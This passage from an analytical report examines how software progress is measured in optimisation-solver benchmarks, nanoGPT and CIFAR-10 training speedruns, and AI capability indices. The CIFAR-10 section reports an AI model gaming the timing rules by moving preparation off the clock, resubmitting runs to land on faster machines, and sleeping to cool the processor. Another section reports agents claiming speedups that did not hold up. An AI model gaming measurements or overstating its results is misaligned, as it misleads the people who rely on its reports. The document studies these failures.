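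The new computer is another possible common cause. If both versions ran on it, its extra speed cancels out, but a version that makes better use of eight cores or of a newer processor's instructions would gain more there than on the old Xeon. Running versions 13 and 14 on both machines would show how much of the 26% depends on the change of computer.

Even if the whole gain is real, it comes from a single release. If the rate of progress has changed, later releases should also bring larger gains than usual. If version 15 gains only about 10%, version 14 will look like a one-off jump. There is also no sign that AI caused the gain. In its press release, Gurobi mentions AI agents as users of the solver but does not credit AI with any of the speedups.

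### The vendor as tester

A vendor can run all its old versions, which outsiders find very hard to do. Koch and colleagues had to get old versions from IBM, FICO and MOSEK, and these failed to run on one of their newer computers. They considered twenty years borderline for such a comparison. Gurobi can rerun versions as old as 1.1 whenever it changes its computer or its test problems, and it can choose from more than 10,000 problems from industry and universities.

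Gurobi sets the rules for its own tests and publishes only averages. For version 14, it discarded 1,044 problems because the versions gave inconsistent answers, and outsiders can't check whether the old versions or the new one were wrong. It uses the same library of problems to test the solver and to measure its progress, so it is more likely to keep changes that happen to suit those problems. Gurobi's own *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way* warns that vendors' benchmarks may rely on selected problems and undisclosed assumptions, and "often mislead more than they inform". Gurobi has also withdrawn from the best-known public tests, which makes its claims harder to check.

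Tuning and favourable selection probably inflate every yearly gain somewhat. As with the claims in Stockfish's release notes, a constant exaggeration would not hide an acceleration, but a change in method from one year to the next is a problem. For version 14, the company changed its computer and stopped reporting hard problems separately.

Gurobi could answer much of this without revealing its customers' data. It could report the gain separately for problems that arrived after the developers had finished a version, since they can't have tuned that version to those problems. Grace made a similar check on SAT solvers by comparing returning problems with newly generated ones. A 26% gain on new problems would be much better evidence that version 14 was an exceptional release.

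## Mittelmann's solver benchmarks after vendors left

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, runs the public tests that Gurobi left. He has compared solvers since the late 1990s, and commercial and open-source developers use his results in their advertising. He publishes times for competing products under the same conditions, which vendors rarely do. But he removes a vendor's results when the vendor objects, and several of the fastest solvers have been dropped from his tables since 2018.

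*Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) lists 22 benchmarks and 46 solvers, 25 of them still in active development. The main mixed-integer benchmark uses 240 problems from the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the library that Koch and colleagues used. Each solver gets two hours per problem on a 12-core AMD desktop. For linear programs, Mittelmann chose 65 problems himself and runs most solvers on an Intel desktop with a limit of 15,000 seconds. He publishes the number of problems each solver solved and its average time, and usually the full log files.

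### The shifted geometric mean

The average he uses is the shifted geometric mean. For N solving times c₁ to c_N and a shift s, it is

M = [(c₁ + s) · (c₂ + s) · … · (c_N + s)]^(1/N) − s

Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, gives 10 seconds as the typical shift for a shifted geometric mean. Suppose a solver needs 1, 90 and 990 seconds for three problems. Adding 10 to each gives 11, 100 and 1,000, whose product is 1,100,000. The cube root is 103.2, and subtracting 10 again leaves 93.2 seconds. The ordinary average is about 360 seconds, nearly all of it from the hardest problem.

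The shift stops very easy problems from dominating the mean. If the developers cut the time for the first problem from 1 second to 0.1, a geometric mean without a shift would fall from 44.7 to 20.7 seconds, but the shifted mean would fall only from 93.2 to 90.3. A tenfold speedup on the hardest problem instead would cut the shifted mean from 93.2 to 39.3.

Mittelmann also publishes a scaled score, which divides each solver's mean time by that of the fastest solver in the table, so the fastest always scores 1. In October 2023, Gurobi averaged 81.5 seconds on the MIPLIB problems and COPT, a newer commercial solver, averaged 126, so COPT scored about 1.5.

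### The departures

Vendors had left the benchmarks before. In 2007, after Mittelmann compared CPLEX with Xpress, the company that then owned Xpress asked him not to include it again. FICO later bought Xpress and asked in 2010 to rejoin.

The larger break came in 2018, at the annual meeting of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Mittelmann had just run the three leading commercial solvers on the new MIPLIB problems and found that Gurobi was 1.48 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 2.01 times as fast as FICO's Xpress. At the meeting, Gurobi advertised factors of 2.69 and 5.51. It had calculated them from 99 of the 240 problems and presented them as Mittelmann's independent analysis.

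Gurobi retracted the claims on 7 November. It admitted that its own staff had chosen the 99 problems, that the choice was unfair, and that Mittelmann had only produced the log files. IBM and FICO still asked him to remove their solvers from all his benchmarks, and he removed Gurobi too. FICO explained publicly that such benchmarks "provide limited value to our customers".

*Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2023) reports that Gurobi returned to selected benchmarks in November 2019. By then newer solvers had begun to replace those that had left. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists COPT, launched by the Chinese company Cardinal Operations in 2019, then MindOpt from Alibaba in 2020 and OptVerse from Huawei in 2021.

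Gurobi withdrew from all the benchmarks in August 2024. MindOpt left the mixed-integer ones a month later and withdrew fully on 24 December, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

### Gurobi's reasons and Mittelmann's account

Gurobi said that many of the test sets are not the size that good practice now requires. It also argued that developers can use machine learning to tune a solver to known problems, and that detecting this and validating solutions takes more time and resources than the administrators have.

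The complaint about the benchmarks' size has some merit. If the speedup on a single problem typically varies by a factor of 2.7, as in the earlier calculation for Gurobi's library, an average over 240 problems has a margin of error of about 13%, which is as much as Gurobi gains in a good year. One of Mittelmann's benchmarks has only 23 problems, which would give a margin of about 50%.

Mittelmann's own results support the concern about tuning. Mittelmann (2024), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, compares the original MIPLIB problems with disguised copies. He had shuffled their rows and columns and simplified them slightly, which leaves the mathematics equivalent. The table gives each solver's average time as a multiple of COPT's:

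| Solver | Original problems | Disguised problems | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | 1 | 1 | 220 | 217 |
| HiGHS (open source) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 159 | 151 |
| SCIP (open source) | 8.6 | 8.8 | 139 | 128 |
| OptVerse (Huawei) | 0.95 | 1.9 | 222 | 203 |
| Taylor (Huawei) | 1.7 | 3.4 | 227 | 181 |
| LeOPT (Lenovo) | 2.9 | 6.7 | 179 | 150 |

Solve times relative to COPT stayed about the same for HiGHS and SCIP but roughly doubled for the last three solvers. Tuning to the published files would produce this pattern, but Mittelmann raises tuning only as a possibility, and the simplification step may have slowed some solvers for other reasons.

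Mittelmann now runs the main mixed-integer benchmark on disguised problems and keeps 16 of the 65 linear programs secret. In 2025, he warned that benchmarks without unknown problems are "prone to AI". Tuning solvers to known problems could make their measured progress accelerate without benefiting users.

Mittelmann puts more emphasis on the vendors' conduct. He blames "an action by Gurobi" for ending the benchmarks' first era and calls optimisation software "a cutthroat business". He reports IBM's complaint that Gurobi had held a CPLEX licence for years while refusing IBM a licence for Gurobi, and adds that Gurobi makes similar accusations against its competitors. He expresses regret about the 2024 withdrawal but does not offer his own explanation for it.

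### When the fastest solver leaves

Suppose three invented solvers each need 20% less time every year, and solver A leaves after 2024. These are the average times in seconds:

| Year | A | B | C | Best published time | B's scaled score | C's scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 160 | 400 | 100 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 80 | 128 | 320 | 80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | (64, unpublished) | 102 | 256 | 102 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
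| 2026 | (51, unpublished) | 82 | 205 | 82 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The best published time is 28% longer in 2025, although every solver improved. In 2026 it is still longer than in 2024, so a chart of the best times would show no progress over two years. The scaled scores instead overstate progress in 2025. C seems to improve by more than a third that year because its time is divided by a different solver's time, and then it seems to stop improving.

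In Mittelmann's October 2025 tables, OptVerse was the fastest solver on the MIPLIB problems, and HiGHS scored 7.55. Mittelmann had announced that he would remove OptVerse after the conference because it was unavailable to others. By the end of November, *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website by Matthias Miltenberger, listed a score of 6.61 for HiGHS, which is its October time divided by COPT's. The score of the solver X-OPT went from 5.81 to 5.09 in the same way.

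A leading solver that stays in the benchmark can also distort the scaled scores by getting faster. A copy of Mittelmann's table in *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) shows that the score of HiGHS worsened from 8.83 to 9.98 between October and December 2023. HiGHS solved 159 problems both times, but Gurobi had become faster. An analyst should therefore use the times in seconds rather than the scaled scores.

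### When a weak solver leaves

Vendors may also leave because they expect to do badly. This hardly affects the record, since a slow solver wasn't setting it, but it exaggerates the improvement in the average. If C had left the invented table instead of A, the geometric mean of the published times would have fallen from 149 seconds in 2024 to 81 in 2025, even though the true improvement was 20%.

Vendor withdrawals can also bias the measured rate of progress. If vendors whose solvers have stopped improving are the most likely to withdraw, the remaining solvers will improve faster than the field as a whole.

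The public record doesn't show whether Gurobi's departure was selective. In October 2023, Gurobi led the mixed-integer benchmark by a wide margin but trailed COPT on the two linear programming benchmarks, by 11% and 36%. MindOpt took 3.7 times as long as Gurobi on the MIPLIB problems, which would fit a selective departure by MindOpt but doesn't prove one.

### New editions of MIPLIB

The benchmark problems change too, because the editors replace them when they become too easy for solvers. *MIPLIB 2024 Submission Now Open* lists editions from 1992, 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. By September 2017, Gurobi solved all 87 problems in the 2010 benchmark set in an average of 28 seconds, so the set could hardly show which solver was better on difficult problems.

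*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) reports that the editors of MIPLIB 2017 received 5,721 problems, kept 1,065 and chose 240 for the benchmark. MIPLIB replaced the first list of benchmark problems with a second version in June 2019, so the benchmark can change even within a single edition.

Mittelmann's results from 2018 show how large the break between editions can be. In June he used 220 solvable problems from the 2010 edition, and in November the 240 new ones. He ran both tests with 12 threads on the same model of Intel processor, and the versions of CPLEX and Xpress had not changed:

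| Solver | June, 2010 edition | November, 2017 edition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 12.8.0 | 73.4 s | 307 s | 4.2 |
| Xpress 8.5.1 | 95.3 s | 416 s | 4.4 |
| Gurobi 8.0.0, then 8.1.0 | 60.9 s | 207 s | 3.4 |

This amounts to an overlap run, the repair described for chess ratings. The times for CPLEX and Xpress both give a conversion factor of about 4.3. At that factor, Gurobi would take 260 seconds on the new problems, but it was about 26% faster. The new version may have been better, or Gurobi's lead may be larger on hard problems, in which case one factor can't convert every solver's times.

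A new edition of a benchmark can change the measured rate of progress as well as the level. Suppose a solver gets 10% faster every year on easy problems and 40% faster on hard ones. If four-fifths of the problems are easy, the geometric mean improves by 15% a year. If a new edition makes four-fifths of them hard, the mean improves by 33% a year. The measured rate more than doubles, even though the solver is improving on each kind of problem at the same rate as before.

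If many of the new problems are too hard to finish, the time limit can also create a false acceleration, as in the earlier example with five problems. If 20% of the problems are easy, 50% are hard and 30% exceed the limit for both versions, the measured gain starts at only 21%.

The next change to the test problems will come with a new edition of MIPLIB, which had a submission deadline of 30 November 2024. In a March 2026 update of *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann still expected the new edition to be published "soon" and asked whether it would be "AI-proof". Anyone who wants an unbroken series will have to keep running the old problems for a few years after it appears.

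### Following the solvers that stayed

To avoid the break caused by a departure, an analyst can track a solver that never left or, better, a constant group of such solvers. A constant-group comparison uses each year's best time among the solvers present in every year as the record. In the invented table, that group is B and C, and its best time falls by 20% every year, as it should.

Three solvers in Mittelmann's mixed-integer results can form such a group. The last column is a rerun after the October 2025 conference, which he included in his March 2026 talk:

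| Solver | October 2023 | October 2025 | Later rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 81.5 s | | |
| COPT | 126 s | 133 s | 101 s |
| HiGHS | 720 s | 880 s | 743 s |
| SCIP | 888 s | 1,175 s | 1,003 s |

With OptVerse removed, the best published time rises from 81.5 seconds in 2023 to 133 in 2025. Gurobi's absence explains most of this, because COPT, in the constant group, went only from 126 to 133. But all three remaining solvers recorded slower times, and it is implausible that two years of development made the software itself slower. Between the two dates, Mittelmann moved the benchmark from an Intel to an AMD desktop and disguised the problems.

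The group still gives a rough lower limit for COPT's progress. SCIP's time rose by 32%, so if its software got no worse, the new conditions slowed it by at least that much. If they slowed every solver equally, COPT's software must have become at least 25% faster over the two years, or about 12% a year, because its time rose by only 6%. The 2024 test partly supports the assumption of equal slowing, since disguising the problems hardly changed the gaps between these three solvers, but the change of processor may still have affected them differently.

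COPT was 32% faster in the rerun than it had been months earlier, but most of this apparent acceleration came with Mittelmann's reshuffling of the problems into a new random order. He had already tried the new order by October 2025, and COPT then averaged 103 seconds instead of 133. OptVerse slowed from 117 seconds to 139, as a solver tuned to the old order would. Tuning doesn't explain why COPT got faster, and a swing of this size suggests that even 240 problems are too few to measure one year's progress.

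### Old logs and old versions

Mittelmann's log files give the time for each problem, so an analyst can recalculate the averages for any group of solvers or problems. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel, Gamrath and colleagues, 2021) used archived logs to compare CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress in 2011 and in December 2018, on the same 87 problems and the same hardware. The average time of the fastest solver on each problem fell from 36.3 to 13.5 seconds, a speedup of roughly 16% a year. The average time of the slowest solver on each problem fell from 113.0 to 31.3 seconds.

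This is a proper constant-group comparison, apart from a newer operating system. Two end points can't show whether the rate changed in between, but logs from the intervening years could. No one can extend the comparison past 2018, because Mittelmann has no public results for CPLEX or Xpress after that.

Mittelmann deleted the departed solvers from his current tables but not from his old talks, and other people have kept copies of the results. Bergdoll's *MIP-2016-regression* archives the solving times from one of the tables for the 2010 edition. Miltenberger's site keeps earlier benchmarks and calculates the best time on each problem across all listed solvers. Miltenberger works for Gurobi, according to his slides for *Gurobi Performance on OET Benchmarks*, but his site covers Gurobi's competitors.

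Rerunning old solver versions would be the best fix, as it was for chess engines, but commercial licences often forbid publishing comparisons. In Mittelmann's 2025 table for nonlinear problems, the Gurobi and Xpress columns contain only the note "publication suppressed". His department also reduced his access to computers late that year.

GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) describes a way around the licences. GAMS, which sells software for writing optimisation models, runs the solvers COPT, CPLEX and Xpress on each problem and publishes only the best, mean and worst of the three results. Mittelmann hosts the results. The benchmark measures how quickly a solver finds good answers within ten minutes, and lower scores are better.

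The group of solvers has stayed the same since March 2026, but the hardware has changed. Between April and May, the combined best score improved from 0.0050 to 0.0040 with identical versions of all three solvers, because GAMS had moved them to a faster processor. In October, GAMS tested new versions on another machine and got 0.0044. It plans to keep that machine, so a usable series could start with the October test. But if one of the three vendors withdrew, outsiders couldn't recalculate the earlier scores without that vendor's solver, because GAMS doesn't publish the individual results.

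None of these obstacles applies to open-source solvers. Anyone can run the 2023 and latest versions of HiGHS and SCIP on Mittelmann's current problems and measure how much of the change since 2023 came from the software.

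## Training speedruns on fixed processors

In a training speedrun, competitors race to train a neural network, adjusting its parameters over many small steps until its predictions meet a set standard. They may change almost everything about the training except the processors and the standard, so a faster time should come from better training software. Competitors publish their code, so outsiders can rerun old entries, as they can with open-source solvers.

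Speedruns are closer to the work of AI companies than chess engines or solvers are. One record-setting run introduced Muon, a new rule for updating a model's weights during training, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

### The rules

In the best-known speedrun, nanoGPT, competitors train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of one) that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%. The contest began with Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That reproduction took 45 minutes to reach the target loss.

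Competitors can't change the text or how it is split into tokens. Because the loss varies from run to run, they have to submit enough runs to show, at a 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The record depends on the rules. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, someone reached 2.77 minutes by splitting the text into tokens more efficiently. Jordan listed the run as notable but didn't count it as a record.

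The CIFAR-10 speedrun uses small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A neural network has to label 94% of the test images correctly after training on a single A100, an older Nvidia processor.

### Where the nanoGPT gains came from

In April 2026, METR published a study of the first 77 nanoGPT records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help classify each record by the origin of its main idea:

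| Origin | Definition | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a technique from a paper or software library directly | 6.7× |
| Adapted | Changes existing work significantly | 3.0× |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to roughly the full 31-fold gain. On a log scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the gain and invented ones for about 14%. Most of the imports came early. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

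METR also graded each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup of about 21 times, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. The largest single cut in training time after the first few months, 30%, came from switching to the newly released library FlexAttention. The grades are somewhat unfair to recent work, because METR reserves "breakthrough" for ideas that others have widely adopted, and adoption takes time.

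### Records credited to AI

When METR did its study, the official history credited four records to an AI system together with a human:

| Record | AI system | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Shared the work among the processors more efficiently |
| 60 | Locus | Combined several steps of the loss calculation into one routine |
| 69 | Aster | Improved how routines read and write memory |
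| 72 | Station | Raised the minimum learning rate and began with shorter texts |

Record 32 cut the time by 1.2%. Station also found that the software had been ignoring one of its settings for months, a bug that human competitors had missed. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same.

Nobody has published how many attempts these systems needed, what they cost or how closely people directed them. In a related contest, the AI company Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times while its two agents worked. Most interventions only checked progress, but some stopped an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method.

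METR's August note counts five records credited to AI, which it says contributed a fairly small share of the overall progress. The fifth may come from Recursive, a company building an automated research system. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that this system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. The improvement of nearly 3% is about twice that of a typical record since early 2025.

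METR (2026) also ran its own agents, starting six models from record 78 (85.56 seconds) and letting each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, as much as one or two human records. The contest's maintainer reviewed their changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

### The slope by period

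The log rate for a period is

r = ln(T₁ / T₂) / Δt

where T₁ and T₂ are the record times at its start and end, and Δt is its length in years. A rate of 0.69 means that training speed doubles in a year. *Modded-NanoGPT* gives dated records up to October 2025. For record 78, only the month is certain, so the table assumes the middle of March 2026.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Log rate per year | Speedup per year |
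|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 2,700 s | 176.0 s | 4.10 | 61× |
| 26 January to 23 August 2025 | 179.8 s (re-timed) | 168.7 s | 0.11 | 1.1× |
| 23 August to 24 October 2025 | 168.7 s | 140.7 s | 1.07 | 2.9× |
| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 140.7 s | 85.6 s | 1.3 | 3.6× |
| March to 11 June 2026 | 85.6 s | 77.5 s | 0.4 | 1.5× |

These rates fit METR's description, in which competitors spent 2024 mostly catching up with known techniques, made little progress from January to August 2025, and have set records regularly since September. The overall rate from August 2025 to June 2026 was 0.97 a year, almost nine times the rate of the months before.

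METR cites an estimate that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware became 707 times faster between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 0.94 a year. The pace since August 2025, 0.97, is close to that long-run rate, so the slow months of 2025 are the exception.

The timing isn't evidence that the AI systems of 2026 raised the rate either. The rate rose about four months before January 2026, METR's suggested breakpoint, and seems to have fallen after March. The final rate is 0.35 if record 78 dates from the first day of March and 0.50 if it dates from the last, both less than half the rate of the preceding winter.

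### More records or better ones

Record times can fall faster because competitors set records more often or because each record is a bigger improvement. Between late January and late August 2025, competitors set seven records, which cut the time by about 1% each. In roughly the next seven months they set fifty, with an average cut of a little over 1.3%. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore came from more frequent records.

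The most likely cause of the change in slope is that people spent more time on the contest. METR interviewed two prolific contributors in 2026 and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the gain from January to August 2025 would have taken about 100 hours, or three to four hours a week, and the gain from then until June 2026 about 1,250 hours, or 30 hours a week. One person working slightly less than full-time could account for the whole change.

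The record list supports this explanation. One contributor, classiclarryd, set 9 of the 17 records between mid-July and the end of October 2025. One of METR's interviewees was active mainly from September or October to December and tried something most days. The top ten of 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup, so one enthusiast joining or leaving can change the rate of improvement.

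However, METR's estimate of the hours is weak. The two contributors recalled their time for only six records. For the rest, METR used an AI model to estimate the effort from the published code, then multiplied the results by 1.58 because the model's estimates for those six were too low. For one record, the model estimated about 7 hours and the contributor reported 40.

METR considers it conceivable that contributors' unreported use of AI caused the acceleration of late 2025 and early 2026. It also found that the effort needed for a 1% improvement has stayed roughly constant, although it expected this to rise as the easy ideas ran out. AI may be one reason, since it could have made each hour of work more productive as the problem became harder. The record list can't confirm this because it doesn't include how long anyone worked or what tools they used. Adding hours worked and AI use to the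 submission form would make the next change in slope much easier to explain.

### Only successes appear

The chart also leaves out failed attempts. METR's interviewees spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One tried about 30 ideas over Christmas, and only one of them led to a record, number 58, which cut the time by 3.1%. If an AI system let people test ten times as many ideas but nearly all of them failed, the chart would hardly change, even though research had changed a great deal.

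Selecting the best of many noisy results can also make it look as if there is progress when there is none. Suppose someone tests 30 useless changes and the error in each timing is 0.3 seconds. The best of them will typically look about 0.6 seconds faster than the existing record, which is as large as the improvement in many real records in 2026.

METR saw this effect in its own agents' results. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both reported steady improvement over their runs, but when METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, these two models' final code was no faster than their starting code. In the official contest, the maintainer verifies each gain before accepting it, which removes most such cases. But the 1% significance test applies to the loss, not the time, so some luck probably remains in the record.

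### Library versions

The rules fix the processors but not all the software that runs on them. Training code relies on PyTorch, a library that translates it into instructions for the processor, and PyTorch's developers keep improving it. Two nanoGPT records came only from switching to a newer version of PyTorch. Record 7 cut the training time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and record 25 cut it from 2.966 to 2.896 minutes. Record 25 accounted for about a third of the progress between January and August 2025.

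A newer version can also make training slower, and then the list treats it differently. In May 2025, Jordan re-timed record 21 with the latest PyTorch, and it took 3.014 minutes instead of 2.997. He entered this as "not a new record", and later records started from the slower time. The upgrade of July, which helped, counted as a record. (He had also altered a few numerical constants in May, so PyTorch may not deserve all the blame.)

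There is a case for counting library upgrades, since they are real software progress and benefit companies that train models. But they don't show whether competitors are getting better at finding improvements. If PyTorch's developers released a much faster version next month, the record time would drop sharply even if competitors were finding improvements no faster than before. Someone could separate the effect of upgrades from the competitors' own improvements by running every tenth record with both an old and a new version of PyTorch on the same machine, much as Fichte and colleagues ran old and new solvers on two computers.

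Another option is to count the arithmetic operations each record needed, since a newer processor or library doesn't change that count. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates these counts and concludes that nearly all the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, including faster libraries, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. This seems too low, since the two PyTorch upgrades alone multiply to 1.12. The operation counts are also estimates made by AI models, but they would still be useful as a second series.

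A separate nanoGPT contest compares optimisers, the rules that update the parameters, by counting training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in that contest. The best run reached the target in 2,726 steps. The step count doesn't depend on the library either, but a method that takes fewer steps may need more time for each one.

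### Amended rules and chained times

Jordan changed the timing rules after record 21. Until then, the first ten training steps were not timed, so that the processors could warm up. He began timing them, which added 0.85 seconds. He also banned a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes before each run to search for faster instructions and saved about 3 seconds of timed training. Together, the changes added 3.8 seconds to the recorded time for the same code.

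He timed record 21 under both sets of rules, so analysts can use that run to link the times before and after the rule change. Joining the two official times without this correction gives a rate of 0.07 a year for January to August 2025, instead of 0.11. That makes the slow period look slower and the acceleration after it look about 50% larger.

A later check found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, had narrowly missed the target loss of 3.28, averaging 3.281. The contest had waived the statistical test for changes that only make the code run faster, because such changes shouldn't affect what the model learns. Jordan suspected that constants he had changed were the cause, and he let the records stand. Part of the work behind record 26 went into bringing the loss back under 3.28, and that work isn't reflected in its time.

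The official times are also calculated rather than measured directly. Processors of the same model differ slightly in speed, so competitors rerun the current record on their own machine, measure how much time their change saves, and subtract that saving from the official record. In METR's example, the record was 86.10 seconds, but the competitor's machine took 86.74 to run the same code. With the new code it took 86.22, a saving of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58.

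Comparing each record with the previous one on the same hardware and library is a good way to handle small differences between machines. However, errors add up along the chain. If each of the 50 records from 29 to 78 had an independent error of 0.1 seconds, the total would be off by about 0.7 seconds, less than 1% of the final time. A bias would matter more. If every improvement were overstated by 0.1 seconds, the total would be off by 5 seconds. Running records 28 and 78 on the same machine would check the whole chain at once.

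### Approaching a floor

Some of the time in a training run goes into loading data and other overheads that better learning methods can't remove, and their share grows as the total shrinks. Suppose these overheads took 30 seconds. At a record of 170 seconds, an idea that saves a tenth of the other 140 seconds would cut the total by 8.2%. At a record of 77.5 seconds, an idea that saves a tenth of the time outside the overheads would cut the total by 6.1%, so progress would seem to slow by a quarter even though the ideas were just as good.

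Nobody knows where the floor is. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* says further gains of several orders of magnitude are possible if competitors can make larger changes to the model's design. The constant cost of a 1% improvement also suggests that the floor was still some way off in spring 2026. But the apparent slowdown since March could be an early sign that the floor is near, and a speedup from AI would be harder to see if it happened at the same time as that slowdown.

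### CIFAR-10 and the disputed record

The CIFAR-10 record is already so short that small details of timing matter. Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* lists a 2.59-second variant of the method from *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), along with the PyTorch version and the processor's power limit. Hiverge's AI system then cut the time by about 23%, to 1.98 seconds. According to METR, this is the latest record that the contest has acknowledged. The improvement isn't unusually large, since the step from 3.29 to 2.59 seconds was a cut of 21%.

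The next claim, from Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, is in dispute. Fulcrum gave three AI models Hiverge's code and asked them to make it faster. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a real improvement, which was to train on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. The technique was common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 speedrun.

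Fable 5 also found ways to lower the measured time without training any faster, which Fulcrum calls specification gaming. It moved the preparation of the images into a setup phase that the clock didn't cover. In some runs it submitted the same code again and again in the hope of landing on a faster machine. It even made the program sleep for 60 seconds before the timed part so that the processor could cool down, which saved about 9 milliseconds. The claimed record depends on how much of this the timing allows:

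| How the run is timed | Time | Cut from 1.978 s |
|---|---|---|
| All preparation counts, average over many machines | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Image preparation doesn't count | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| Image preparation doesn't count, fast machines only | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

Fulcrum claims only the 1.828 seconds, which it measured over 200 runs after removing the tricks. METR still lists the claim as unacknowledged and mentions the gaming as a caveat. Fulcrum's correction looks careful, but the company both ran the experiment and graded the result, so an independent rerun would be useful.

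The timing setup can also change the measured size of earlier gains. On the system Fulcrum used for its experiment, the 2.59-second code took 3.7 seconds and Hiverge's took 2.16, which would make Hiverge's improvement 42% instead of 23%. Fulcrum describes the timing differences as slight, and it may have run the older code with a longer training schedule to make sure the code reached 94%. With only a handful of records, one such difference could be mistaken for a change in the rate of progress. To compare the pace before and after AI systems joined the CIFAR-10 contest, an analyst should first time all the old entries on one machine.

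## Capability indices of frontier models, where conditions are not fixed

Speedrun competitors all train on the same processors. AI companies often use more computing power for a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, than they did for the last one. They may also let the model think for longer or give it new tools. Any of these changes can raise its score. Forecasters still use these scores because they want to predict the progress of the most capable AI systems.

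### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years because the best models come close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. It uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

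s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that every benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

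Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model, released halfway between them, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 20 points, above the old model and 20 below the new one, so the new model leads the old one by about 40 points. The third model serves the same purpose as an overlap run in chess ratings, with the same risk of a stretched scale. If the hard benchmark's slope were really 0.2, the second gap would be only 10 points, and the rate of progress would seem to have halved.

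Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The data have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It also warns that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.

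### METR's time horizon

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These are human working times, and the model may take much more or less time.

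The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so analysts report its doubling time. Epoch AI reports that when it launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. The two measures often agree, but they score many of the same models, so both would rise if developers increased the reasoning time of all their models.

### What changes from model to model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to remove the effect of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It assumes that

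C = k · ln F + b

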